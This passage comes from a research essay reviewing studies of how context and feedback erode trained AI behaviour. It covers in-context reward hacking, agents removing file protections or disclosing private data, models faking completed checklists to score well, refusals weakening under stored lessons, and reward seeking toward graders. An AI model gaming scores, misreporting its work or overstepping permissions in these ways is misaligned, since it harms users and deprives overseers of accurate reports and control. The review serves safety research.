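examples. Making a behaviour a thousand times rarer is therefore worth a great deal in contexts that contain no examples of it, but in a context that keeps supplying them it buys only ten more.

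The same arithmetic protects a run that starts well, since each step of good conduct in the history halves the odds of B. An agent's own lapses also enter its history, but for an ideal Bayesian reasoner they would not snowball on average. A lapse raises the probability of B and a clean step lowers it, and the two effects cancel in expectation when the reasoner's own probabilities generate the steps. A standard theorem implies that if B starts at one in a thousand, the chance that its probability ever reaches one half is at most one in 500, however long the run. On this account, systematic drift has to come from outside, through feedback or text that other people or agents wrote. A model that gave its own output too much weight would lose this protection.

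### Two ways to do better than a low prior

If a model's prior probability for a behaviour is exactly zero, no number of examples can raise it. Fine-tuning does not reduce the prior to zero, but developers might achieve this if the model never learned the behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, contrasts fine-tuning, which often leaves the underlying abilities in place, with filtering dangerous material out of the original training data. In one 2026 project it describes, models with 6.9 billion weights trained on filtered data still resisted malicious fine-tuning after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats.

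Filtering suits specialist knowledge, but it would be much harder to filter out cutting corners or hiding mistakes, since ordinary text is full of both. A behaviour that is absent from the training data may also still have a non-zero prior. When Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on enough different rules, the models also solved rules they had not been trained on.

Training could also make the model learn the behaviour more slowly, by lowering K or by bringing the ratio closer to 1. With K at 0.1, it takes about 100 examples instead of ten to overcome a prior of one in a thousand. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) found that fine-tuning against many-shot jailbreaking also slowed a model's in-context learning of unwanted behaviour. Part of the disagreement over what alignment training changes therefore comes from people meaning different kinds of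 training.

### What fine-tuning changed in small networks

To see which of these quantities fine-tuning affects, Arora and colleagues used artificial data for which they knew the right answers. They generated text from five hidden Markov models, random processes that move between unseen states and emit symbols. All five were equally common in training. The researchers trained small transformers of up to 16 layers on the text, then gave them several sequences from one process and measured how well they predicted the next symbols. Networks with at least three layers learned from the examples, and the priors that the researchers recovered from their formula were roughly equal, consistent with the training data.

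Next, the researchers tried to make the networks favour one process over the other four. In supervised fine-tuning, they trained the networks on more text from the favoured process. A fairly small amount strongly changed the fitted prior but left the networks' knowledge of the other processes mostly intact, so examples could bring the suppressed processes back. More fine-tuning degraded that knowledge too. Larger networks needed more fine-tuning before the prior shifted. They had given every network the same amount of computation in its original training, because otherwise the small ones were undertrained, which exaggerated the effect of size.

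The researchers also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of outputs and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. DPO changed more of what the networks had learned, including what they had learned about the process it was supposed to favour. It also changed the shape of the learning curves, and every formula the researchers tried fitted the curves less well as training went on.

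These results don't support a general rule that fine-tuning changes only the prior, because the effect depended on the method and amount of fine-tuning. The relation to size is more worrying for developers because, if it holds for much larger models, a given amount of fine-tuning would suppress less in them. But the largest of these networks had only 114 million weights, and its five processes are very different from human conduct.

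### Llama before and after instruction training

Arora and colleagues then compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Base has only learned to predict text, while Instruct has also been fine-tuned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Instruct started with lower priors for harmful compliance and for three unpleasant personality traits, but with enough examples the fitted probability of each behaviour still rose close to 1. They conclude that instruction training changed how likely the behaviours were without changing what the model knew about them, perhaps because it uses much less computation than the original training.

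The fitted values of K in their appendix are less tidy.

| Behaviour | K, Base | K, Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 |
| Complying with harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 |

For the three traits, K fell by more than half, which on its own would slow learning, as developers would want. But the speed of learning also depends on the ratio. The trait questions had yes-or-no answers, and the fitted probability that a persona gave its own answer rose from roughly 0.6 in Base to at least 0.98 in Instruct. If each persona gives the remaining probability to the opposite answer, one psychopathy example would multiply the odds by about 1.08 in Base and 1.3 in Instruct, so Instruct would learn the trait faster despite its lower K.

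For harmful requests, K more than doubled, while the probability that a complying model gives to a typical compliant answer fell from 0.85 to 0.39. The formula also fitted those data much worse than the data on traits. The fits therefore do not show that instruction training changed only the prior. The finding that the behaviours came back is more secure, because it depends much less on how one divides the curve into a prior and a speed of learning.

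### Other curves fit as well

Interpreting K or ρ assumes that the Bayesian formula is right. Arora and colleagues compared it with three non-Bayesian formulas on seven instruction-trained models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights. The average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian formula and between 0.160 and 0.168 for the others. In the small networks, the Bayesian formula was best at predicting a whole curve from its first 5%, with an error of 0.049 against 0.062 for the next best formula, but this advantage mostly disappeared once the fit used 20% of the curve. Arora and colleagues "do not claim to have proven that LLMs are Bayesian learners".

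Later work strengthened the case for a separate prior. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, combined examples with activation steering. They fitted

log odds = b + am + γN^(1−α),

where b is the log of the prior odds, m is the strength of the steering, N is the number of examples, and a, γ and α are constants. Steering moved the whole learning curve left or right, as a change in the prior would. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B, and tests on two other models of similar size gave similar results.

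The exponent 1 − α means that each further example adds less evidence than the one before, which makes a low prior more valuable. Without steering, B overtakes G at

N = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)).

If α were 0.5 and 10 examples were enough to overcome a prior of one in a thousand, overcoming a prior of one in a million would take about 40 examples, rather than the 20 predicted by the simple version. Enough examples would still overcome a low prior, but developers would gain more from lowering it than in the simple version.

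Bigelow and colleagues fitted their formula to averages over many contexts, and it describes individual answers less well. They also considered only two alternatives at a time, whereas a real instruction can have many possible readings, some of which may start out more likely than others. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) proposes that a more complicated hypothesis starts with lower odds and so needs more evidence. If that applies to goals, a model would need fewer hints to adopt a simple unintended goal, such as making a counter show zero, than an elaborate one.

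Studies of what happens inside models don't settle the question either. The shallow alignment hypothesis holds that fine-tuning changes refusals and other visible responses more readily than knowledge and reasoning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, finds the evidence compatible with this hypothesis in some models, but does not establish that fine-tuning affects only style. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026) argues from theory, based on how the attention mechanism weighs different parts of a context, that training can in principle make good behaviour permanently stable against a particular rival. But the competition within attention remains, so an unfamiliar subject could make the model tip into bad behaviour again. That would be a serious limit for goals that developers did not foresee, though the argument is about the content of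 a model's answers rather than its goals.

### Five easy problems

Deployed models learn more often from the rewards their own actions bring than from a series of ready-made examples of misconduct, which they rarely see. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested whether that kind of experience could override a trained habit. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, to use a Python tool on mathematical problems. They trained one version with DPO and another with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same problem. The GRPO version earned 1 point for a correct answer and half a point for using the tool.

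In the test, the penalty was 0.7 units for using the tool and 0.2 for reasoning without it. The model worked through up to five easy problems that it could solve without the tool, and a record of its choices and rewards stayed in the context. It then attempted one of 157 hard problems, where the tool was often useful.

| Model | Tool use on hard problems, at first | After five easy problems | Accuracy, at first | After five easy problems |
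|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no tool training | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| With DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| With GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |

The GRPO version's use of the tool fell from 90 problems to 27, a drop far too large to be chance. It ended up using the tool on 12 fewer problems than the model without tool training, but that difference could be chance.

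The same five easy problems divided the odds of tool use by 2.5 in the version of Qwen without tool training, by 3.6 in the DPO version and by 6.5 in the GRPO version. If tool training had changed only the prior, these factors should have been about equal, and the GRPO version would have used the tool on about 35% of the hard problems, twice the actual rate. The comparison is rough because the percentages average over problems of different difficulty. But there is no sign that the training made the habit harder to change, and it may have made the model more responsive to rewards.

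### Whether a tool habit can stand in for values

Han and colleagues interpret the result as the erosion of alignment. This interpretation has some merit, because developers also use DPO and reinforcement learning to teach models to be honest and to refuse harmful requests. If five easy problems can undo one trained preference, we need a reason to think that other trained preferences are more secure.

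The test prompt partly explains why the model used the tool less. It included instructions to maximize reward and choose the strategy with the highest expected reward. A correct answer on an easy problem was worth 1.2 units, of which the model kept 1.0 by reasoning alone and 0.5 with the tool. Using the tool less on easy problems therefore followed the instructions. If the model made a mistake, it was using the tool less on hard problems too.

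Even that is uncertain. Han and colleagues set the reward for solving a hard problem at 5.0, which makes the tool worth using if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. At that reward, the GRPO version's average earnings on hard problems fell from 2.47 units to 1.97. But the example prompt in their appendix offers 1.2 for a correct answer to a hard geometry question. At 1.2, the tool is worth using only if it adds about 42 points, and the same change in behaviour would have raised average earnings slightly, from 0.22 to 0.26. A model that relied on the figure in the prompt therefore had good reason to stop using the tool.

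The experiment is good evidence that a weakly trained habit can give way quickly when it conflicts with a stated goal, but much weaker evidence about values that a model has many reasons to keep. It doesn't show that an agent would begin to deceive its user after a few rewarded lies. In the test, the model's only reason to use the tool was to get answers right, whereas a model usually learns honesty from an enormous amount of text as well as from fine-tuning. The tool training was also light, with the GRPO version making a single pass through 512 problems. Kutasov and colleagues found that training worked better when the model also reasoned about its values, and the tool training didn't include this.

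### Investing together

Han and colleagues also ran an eight-agent game that they describe as a test of collusion. In each of three rounds, every agent chose whether to collude. If enough did, everyone's capital grew by 20%. If too few did, the colluders lost 20% and the rest kept what they had. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B not to collude.

When collusion needed four agents to succeed, the untrained model colluded 76.8% of the time at first, the DPO version 57.1% and the GRPO version 35.7%. The rates then rose as the agents saw collusion succeed. In one run with GRPO-trained agents, five of the eight colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. When collusion needed six or eight agents, early attempts failed, and collusion often fell almost to zero by the last round. Experience in the context could therefore weaken or strengthen the trained behaviour, depending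 on whether collusion succeeded.

The "collusion" here was milder than the name suggests. The prompt told agents to maximize their final capital and asked whether they would "invest" in a shared pool. A successful investment harmed nobody, and under the prompt's rules it also benefited agents who had kept their money. Training had taught the agents to turn down a choice that could help everyone, and they dropped that preference once they saw that it cost them money. This is closer to the tool experiment than to agents agreeing to defraud someone.

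A third experiment had a different result. Eight agents bargained over a number, such as a city's night-time noise limit, some assigned to push it up and the others down. A violation was any proposal that failed to move the number in the agent's assigned direction. Over six rounds, violations became more common in GPT-4.1-mini and untrained Qwen3-4B, but stayed low in a version of Qwen3-4B trained with DPO to keep to its role.

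The trained behaviour may have lasted in the bargaining experiment because the training and the prompt agreed. The prompt assigned each agent a side and the training reinforced it, whereas in the other two experiments the prompt rewarded agents for abandoning what they had learned. The bargaining version was also trained for eight passes through its data and the tool versions for only one, so comparing the two experiments doesn't isolate the cause. The bargaining result is still evidence against the idea that trained behaviour always wears away as feedback accumulates.

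### Stronger models

These were small models, and GPT-4.1-mini, the commercial model in the tool experiment, gave up the tool much less readily. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models in a different experiment. Each agent managed a fund in a simulated stock market and was instructed to maximize profit, while stakeholders' messages urged it to care about the environment instead. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal, but the newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B, showed essentially no drift.

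The researchers then gave the newer models the history of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and let them continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly kept drifting. Models that reasoned before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the instructed goal. In a similar test in a simulated emergency room, most models recovered.

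This fits the Bayesian account fairly well. An agent that resists 30 steps of pressure to drift builds up a history of its own good conduct. The inherited history instead contained 30 steps that appeared to be the model's own, and many of them had drifted. A developer who tests only runs that the model started could miss this effect, which matters most where agents take over one another's work.

However, the goal that Menon and colleagues tested came from the prompt, so they did not measure whether a long context weakens something that alignment training put in the weights. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring this. It let agents built on Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures and tools in response to feedback on ordinary office and household tasks, while the weights stayed fixed. The changes usually helped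 the agents complete more tasks, but they also led to failures such as disclosing private information or acting without permission. Matched agents that could not rewrite anything stayed safe.

Respect for privacy is a much better stand-in for values than a tool habit is. But Das and colleagues searched for these failures, revising the tasks over several attempts to find cases where the changing agent failed and the fixed one did not. Their results therefore show that useful feedback can lead a current model into unsafe conduct, but not how often it does. The agents' notes also carried over from one task to the next, so the notes had longer to build up than they would in a single context.

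### Patterns and goals

In the Bayesian account, a behaviour is only a set of probabilities for what comes next. An agent with a goal also changes its actions when different ones would serve the goal better. Han and colleagues did not test for this, though they could have told their agents after the fifth easy problem that the tool was now free. An agent that was avoiding the tool to save money would have started using it again, while one that had fallen into a pattern would have continued without it. Without that test, we cannot tell from the fall in tool use whether the agents' goals had changed.

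Menon and colleagues found signs that context can influence a model's actions without changing what it takes its goal to be. In one version of their experiment, the agent had to reduce emissions for 32 steps and then return to maximizing profit. When newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini ten steps after the switch, most of them identified profit as the current goal and put new money into profitable shares. Yet they kept the environmental shares that the fund already held, although their instructions required them to use the whole budget. Vague instructions can cause similar behaviour. In a simpler test, where the instructed goal never changed, GPT-5-mini took over GPT-4o-mini's history and returned reliably to the goal only when the prompt explicitly included existing holdings.

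The distinction also affects how much evidence a long record of good behaviour provides. Suppose the complaints agent has answered 500 complaints in one run when the shop adds the "close" command. Its history of answering makes another answer more likely, so it may well keep answering for a while, whichever way it reads its instruction. But we would expect all 500 answers under either reading, so, like the complaints in training, they don't change the odds between the two.

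## Can feedback within a context create goals nobody gave?

Past answers alone give the complaints agent no reason to reinterpret its instruction, but feedback might. Suppose the shop starts showing the agent a customer rating after each case. Customers who get their money back leave high ratings, and after a while the agent offers refunds to people who never asked for one. Nobody gave it the goal of handing out money, and its weights have not changed. Researchers have observed similar behaviour, but it has several possible explanations, only one of which involves a new goal.

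### When harm rises with the score

Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, describe how this can happen through what they call in-context reward hacking. A model's output affects the world, the effects come back into its context, and the model adjusts its next output. Over several rounds, it gets better at a stated or implied objective and causes harmful side effects.

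Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LCO*, give a formal definition. Let u be the instruction and τₜ the run up to round t, and suppose people rate the run's helpfulness R_h and its safety R_s. In-context reward hacking has occurred by round t if

R_h(u, τₜ) > R_h(u, τ₁) and R_s(u, τₜ) < R_s(u, τ₁).

Pan and colleagues studied two ways that feedback within a context could lead a model to pursue goals nobody gave it. In output refinement, the model keeps rewriting its answer. In policy refinement, it changes how it goes about the task, for instance after a tool returns an error.

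Their example of output refinement is an agent that tries to increase engagement on Twitter. It writes a post, and in each later round it retrieves what it wrote before and tries to make it more engaging. The posts and numbers below are invented.

| Round | Post | Engagement | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | My train was late again today. | 3 | 0.02 |
| 2 | Late again. Does anyone at this railway own a clock? | 5 | 0.06 |
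| 3 | Third late train this week. Who is in charge here? | 6 | 0.05 |
| 4 | This railway treats its passengers like fools. | 7 | 0.15 |
| 5 | The idiots who run this railway should all be sacked. | 9 | 0.45 |

Each step is small, and an evaluator who saw only the first post would find nothing wrong. Kendall's coefficient, a standard measure of trend, compares every pair of rounds. Here the later post is more toxic in nine of the ten pairs and less toxic in one, so the coefficient is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Wan and colleagues reran this experiment with GPT-3.5 judging engagement, and used the coefficient to find the share of runs in which toxicity tended to rise.

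The researchers tested policy refinement with simulated tools. For example, an agent that finds a file protected might remove the protection to finish deleting files. GPT-4 judged how often the agents behaved unsafely. The researchers also tried a prompt telling the model to put safety before the task.

| Model | Runs with rising toxicity | With safety-first prompt | Unsafe tool runs | With safety-first prompt |
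|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 54.5% | 42.1% | 31.7% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4 | 76.0% | 70.0% | 22.2% | 16.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.8% | 35.0% | 21.5% | 17.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85.0% | 70.0% | 33.1% | 14.6% |

Random fluctuation alone would raise toxicity in about half the runs, so GPT-3.5's figure is barely above chance, although its average trend was statistically significant. The other three figures are clearly higher. These percentages don't measure how toxic the posts became, because a run counts the same whether toxicity rises slightly or a lot.

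When the researchers allowed up to two simulated tool errors per run instead of none, GPT-3.5's rate of unsafe behaviour rose from 10% to 32%. With up to three errors it fell to 8%, perhaps because the agent gave up. GPT-4's rate did not rise with errors, and it tended to stop when it could no longer finish the task safely.

### Better prompts and larger models

In slides for a talk on their work, Pan and colleagues report that both kinds of refinement increased with more rounds of feedback, and that neither prompting nor larger models solved the problem. People may forget to mention a safety constraint, and a model may not follow one they do mention.

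The later experiments support the point about size fairly well. Llama, with 405 billion weights, had the highest rates in both tests, and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5 on toxicity, though better with tools. The evidence on prompts is more favourable to developers. The safety-first prompt helped in every case, though often only partly. Wan and colleagues also had the model list three to five specific constraints before it started, such as leaving protected files alone. This step alone cut the share of GPT-4 runs with rising toxicity from 76% to 42%, so toxicity no longer tended to rise. In GPT-3.5 it also made the gains in engagement less consistent, so some of the improvement may have come from the model optimizing less.

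### Learning from numbers alone

The engagement agent could read its old posts and guess what would make them more popular. The models that Song and colleagues tested had less information, since their only feedback was a score. With this feedback, GPT-4.1 solved 90% of 100 Game of 24 problems within 50 attempts. When it made 50 separate attempts instead, it solved 49%, even though the researchers used the true answers to pick the best attempt. Self-Refine and Reflexion, two methods in which the model comments on its work in words, solved 47% and 44%.

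In this experiment, GPT-4.1 scored its own steps. After each step of a solution, it used a second prompt to rate from 0 to 3 how likely the remaining numbers were to reach 24. The model thus improved without outside feedback, presumably because judging a step is easier than finding one.

A model that scores itself could also learn to raise its scores without doing better work. Song and colleagues' writing task offers a partial check. GPT-4.1 had to write four paragraphs that each ended with a given sentence, and it rated its own coherence from 1 to 10. A separate automated judge preferred the final versions to those from Reflexion in 59% of comparisons, and to the best of many independent attempts in 94%. The model's score and the judge's preference improved together, so there was no sign of reward hacking. However, both evaluations came from language models, which could miss the same flaws.

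A model can improve with scores in its context without the scores causing the improvement. The best evidence that the scores did cause it comes from a task in which the model tried to reproduce the abstracts of papers published after its training data ended. Its score was the share of the real abstract's wording it matched. The model with scores kept improving for 200 rounds, while other methods soon stopped improving. Some of that gain may have come from length, since longer answers can match more words.

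### When only a false report scores well

In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) gave models tasks in which scoring well conflicted with being honest. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-preview and o1-mini, all of which OpenAI had trained to be helpful, harmless and honest. In one task, a user asked the model to check whether a list of preparations was complete. Some items were unfinished, but the model could earn a high score only by making it appear that everything was done. After each low score, the researchers asked the model to reflect on how it could do better and try again, with all its earlier attempts still in the context.

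GPT-4o-mini never gamed the task in 10,000 single attempts, but it did so in 2% of runs with repeated reflection. Extra attempts alone could not explain the increase. That result puts the rate per attempt very probably below 0.03%, so even with ten independent attempts per run, fewer than about 0.3% of runs would include gaming. In the other models, reflection raised the rate from just above zero to as much as 97%, and the more capable models needed fewer rounds.

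According to the prompt, the models were in training and helpful, harmless answers would get the highest scores. The scores they received contradicted that rule. To score highly, a model had to rely on the scores rather than the prompt's description of them, and many did.

There are reasons not to read too much into the 97%. No honest answer could earn a high score, and each run ended as soon as the model succeeded, so a model that answered dishonestly once counted the same as one that would always do so. McKee-Reid and colleagues also note that many transcripts did not show a coherent plan to deceive. In some, the model tried to complete the missing work although the prompt had said it was too late. In the most serious task, where a high score required rewriting the code that calculated the reward, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o-mini did so through reflection alone.

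### Lessons from an agent's own record

In these experiments the model repeated one task, but an agent can also carry lessons between tasks as text in its context. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied how such lessons affect an agent's behaviour in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through ordinary software problems for three rounds and write down strategies that had helped. They then put those strategies in its context and asked it for harmful programs. It refused 54.4% of these requests, compared with 99.4% without the strategies. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, so in about a quarter of cases the agent neither refused nor carried out the request.

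The weights stayed the same, so text about legitimate programming had evidently weakened a behaviour that alignment training had made almost universal. But the researchers compared the strategies only with no strategies, so we can't tell whether the advice itself mattered or whether any long text about coding would have had a similar effect.

A second experiment came closer to the refund example. Shao's group wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of earlier actions and the feedback they had received. In one medical case, where calm reassurance had earned good feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. Seven models made such harmful choices 71.8% of the time on average. GPT-5 had the lowest rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. Without the records, no model made a harmful choice in any of the cases.

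The researchers had written these records to make a harmful shortcut look successful, so the rates measure how easily the models can be misled rather than how often they are misled in practice. In a simulation where the record built up by itself, an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B dealt with customers for 100 rounds. The researchers tested it on ten questions every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 50 and was much worse at round 60. Between those two tests, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, according to the logs.

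This was a single simulated history with few test questions, but it fits poorly with the idea that conduct worsens a little with every step. Five tests in a row were clean and the sixth was not, because of a particular event rather than the length of the run. Evaluators who forecast behaviour from a smooth trend would miss a change like this.

Telling the agents to treat their records as references and decide independently reduced the rate of harmful choices from 71.8% to 51.4% and raised the coding agent's refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Neither rate returned to its original level.

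### Newer models

Much of this evidence is now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o1-preview are several generations old and even the 2026 rerun of the engagement experiment used older models. Newer models also resisted the pressure that made GPT-4o-mini drift in Menon and colleagues' stock-market experiment.

Misleading feedback can still make fairly recent models perform worse. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four versions of smaller models on 184 programming problems. A model wrote a program, saw the result of one failed test, and revised its program up to eight times. For each problem, the researchers had swapped the expected outputs of two tests, so a correct program would fail both. Every model's success rate fell over the revisions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse, although it improved steadily when all the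 tests were right. GPT-5 tended to change its program to suit a wrong test and change it back when a correct one appeared.

For most of the models, the most common error was to conclude that they had misunderstood the problem and solve a different one. A person reading the resulting program might see an honest attempt at the wrong task, so this failure is harder to spot than an added line that returns the wrong answer for one particular input. Few of the models cheated in such an obvious way.

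Two further studies cover newer models but test something different from reward hacking. In *Under the Influence* (2026), a second model gave agents deliberately bad advice, and Claude Opus 4.8's web navigation performance fell by 75%. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) followed eight leading models through ten rounds of reflection on tasks that combined an innocent request with a malicious goal. In the strongest models, the severity of the harm grew by only 2% to 3% per round, or about 20% to 30% over the whole run. The models often noticed the malicious step without removing it, so the harm persisted more than it escalated.

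Recent models are therefore still easy to mislead through their context, but these results do not show that harm generally increases with each round.

### Three explanations for the same behaviour

The agent described earlier has paid refunds in most of its past cases and received high ratings for them. It might keep paying refunds because it was instructed to raise its ratings and refunds raise them. It might have inferred from the ratings that the shop really wants it to pay refunds. Or it might simply be repeating the behavior that already fills its context.

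Two changes to the experiment would distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could flip the ratings in the record, so that refunds appear to have scored badly. They could also leave the ratings unchanged but instruct the model to follow the shop's refund policy instead of instructing it to raise the ratings.

| Why the agent pays refunds | After flipping the ratings | After changing the instruction |
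|---|---|---|
| It pursues the score it was told to raise | It stops | It stops |
| It infers a goal from the ratings | It stops | It continues |
| It imitates its earlier output | It continues | It continues |

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) ran the first of these tests in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, using coding problems and simulated science experiments. They showed models their earlier attempts with true scores, flipped scores, random scores or no scores. Qwen3.5-9B improved over fresh attempts in every condition, and by nearly as much with flipped scores as with true ones. They also showed six models the same five attempts at each problem with different scores. Models did better with the attempts than without them in 147 of 360 model-problem pairs, but true scores led to better results than both flipped and random scores in only 14 of those 147.

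Imitation explains this best. When the researchers showed Qwen3.5-9B ten earlier programs without scores, the share of its new programs that matched one of the ten rose from 16% to 34%. The share was still about 27% when they marked all ten as complete failures, and about 30% when they told the model to try something different. The scores had a small effect in the expected direction. The model copied the best program in 3.0% of its answers when it saw the true score and in 1.6% when that score was flipped.

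These findings are hard to reconcile with those of Song and colleagues, whose models did worse without scores. The two groups used different models. Kwon, Koh and colleagues tested models with up to 9 billion weights, plus three mid-range commercial models of undisclosed size. Larger models may make more use of scores. Flipping the scores for GPT-4.1 in the Game of 24 would test this directly.

Imitation cannot explain the other main results, though. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, a model that copied its earlier output would have kept its correct program. So would a model that followed its instructions, because the written problem stayed the same and was still correct. The models changed the program because of the feedback, often after deciding that the task must be different from the one they had read. This is the clearest case of a model inferring a goal from feedback. McKee-Reid's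 models also moved away from the honest attempts in their context. They may have been pursuing the score they had been told about, or they may have inferred from the score that the user wanted a false report. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

The simplest explanation for the engagement agent's behavior is that it followed its instructions. The refund agent is harder to classify because removing its record removes both the earlier actions and their ratings. Its harmful choices then fell to zero, which would happen whether it had been drawing inferences from the ratings or imitating the actions. One highly rated refund among some 60 cases seems too little to imitate, but the refund was recent, which can make copying much more likely. When Kwon, Koh and colleagues moved the best program to the end of the context, the model copied it in 13.2% of its answers, up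 from 3.0%.

The distinction matters for oversight because the remedies differ. If an agent is pursuing a stated score, a better instruction should help. If it is imitating its own output, clearing its record should help, and replacing the record with a summary might too. When the researchers gave Qwen3.5-9B written summaries of its attempts instead of the programs themselves, matches with the earlier programs fell to about 12%. An agent that infers goals from feedback is harder to correct, since developers want it to learn from feedback when the feedback is right.

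### Is the instruction to blame?

One can object that these failures come from poorly specified goals and have little to do with oversight. Someone who asks only for engagement should expect provocative posts. On this view, alignment training worked as intended because the model followed its instructions, and the person who chose the score made the mistake.

The objection is only partly persuasive for the engagement agent. Wan and colleagues point out that users cannot list every safety requirement, so developers rely on alignment training to fill the gaps. When asked, GPT-4 listed sensible constraints and then mostly kept to them. It evidently knew what the user had left out, but its training had not led it to apply that knowledge without a reminder.

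The other cases fit the objection less well. Chen and colleagues gave their models a correct description of each problem, and the error was in the feedback. When Shao's coding agent stopped refusing harmful requests, it had no faulty score to pursue. Developers can try to write better instructions, but they can't anticipate all the broken tests, unrepresentative ratings and lessons from other tasks that a run will contain.

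Training before release can still help with this. Chen and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning on coding increased cases of reward hacking in Qwen3 8B from 229 to 855, but adding examples with wrong test results to the training reduced them to 85. The improvement also lasted through eight revisions, although training had included at most three. But the wrong results in training were of the same kind as those in the evaluation, and the retrained model did slightly worse on a separate set of problems where the feedback was sound. It had apparently become more reluctant to accept corrections in general.

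## What does training across many graded tasks teach a model to pursue?

The bandit network that practised on 20,000 slot machines learned to find out which lever paid on the current machine and pull it, rather than to prefer the left or right lever on every machine. Developers now train language models by reinforcement learning on large collections of tasks, each with its own grader, an automated process that scores the model's output. One grader runs tests on a program, and another compares a number with the known answer. Some researchers worry that this training teaches models a similar rule, which is to find out what earns points in the current context and pursue it. The weights would store that rule, and the context would determine what the model pursues.

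A model with this rule would treat a user's instruction mainly as evidence about what will score well. That evidence is usually good, so the model would normally do as the user asked. But if the context contained better evidence, such as a file with the scoring code, the model would follow that instead.

### Why good scores cannot expose the rule

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this tendency reward seeking and defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader may also be an evaluation or a monitor, so the tendency can matter after training ends. It can also vary with context. A model might think about graders when it writes code, because the work resembles its training, but not when it chats.

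Reward hacking, which means taking actions that score well but that the designers did not intend, is different from reward seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a game-playing agent that spun its boat around because that earned points, although the agent had no concept of a reward. Meinke's opposite example is a model that sees it could write a program that only returns the answers the tests expect, but solves the problem properly because it reasons that a grader would probably catch the shortcut. That model is seeking reward without hacking, and its score looks the same as an honest model's.

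Suppose that graders reward exactly what the developers intended on 9,900 of 10,000 training tasks, and something else on the other 100. On the 9,900 tasks, a reward seeker, which always does what the grader rewards, scores the same as a model that always does what the developers intended. On the other 100, the reward seeker scores higher. The model that does what the developers intended can score higher only if the reward seeker misjudges a grader or wastes effort thinking about it.

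Hubinger and colleagues had already pointed out that training can't separate two objectives that lead to the same actions. The usual remedy is to add training cases where the objectives lead to different actions, but this works less well against reward seeking. In the coin experiment, moving the coin in a few episodes was enough to separate "get the coin" from "go right", but no position of the coin separates "get the coin" from "get whatever scores". Each new training case comes with a grader, and a reward seeker that correctly works out what the grader rewards will pass.

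### A loop that looks further ahead

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied an earlier case in which training produced behaviour that the objective did not seem to reward. They wanted agents that pursued only their immediate reward, and built a simple test to check for this. At each step the agent either cooperates or defects. Defecting gives a higher reward now, while cooperating raises the reward at the next step.

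Suppose defecting adds 1 to an agent's current reward and cooperating adds 2 to its next one. A short-sighted agent should always defect, because its objective doesn't include the next reward, and over ten steps it collects 10. An agent that always cooperates collects 18, because the reward for its last act of cooperation comes after the ten steps are over.

Krueger's group then added an outer loop, which trains several agents side by side and periodically replaces the weaker ones with copies of the stronger. The inner training still counted only immediate reward, but the outer loop compared the agents' total reward over many steps, so it favoured any agent that happened to cooperate. Some of the agents learned to cooperate, responding to an incentive that was already in the environment before the outer loop was added.

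Cooperation can be harmful. For a system that recommends news articles, investing in the next step would mean changing readers so that they become easier to please. Krueger's group found that their agents passed the test again when they rotated them among several environments, so that any investment benefited a different agent.

Language model developers also run outer loops when they compare versions of a model and keep the training settings that give the best results over many benchmarks. That selection could favor a rule that earns slightly more reward on most tasks, even if training on any single task does little to teach it. The analogy to Krueger's agents is limited because they were tiny and had no grader to reason about.

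### Choosing between the grader and the user

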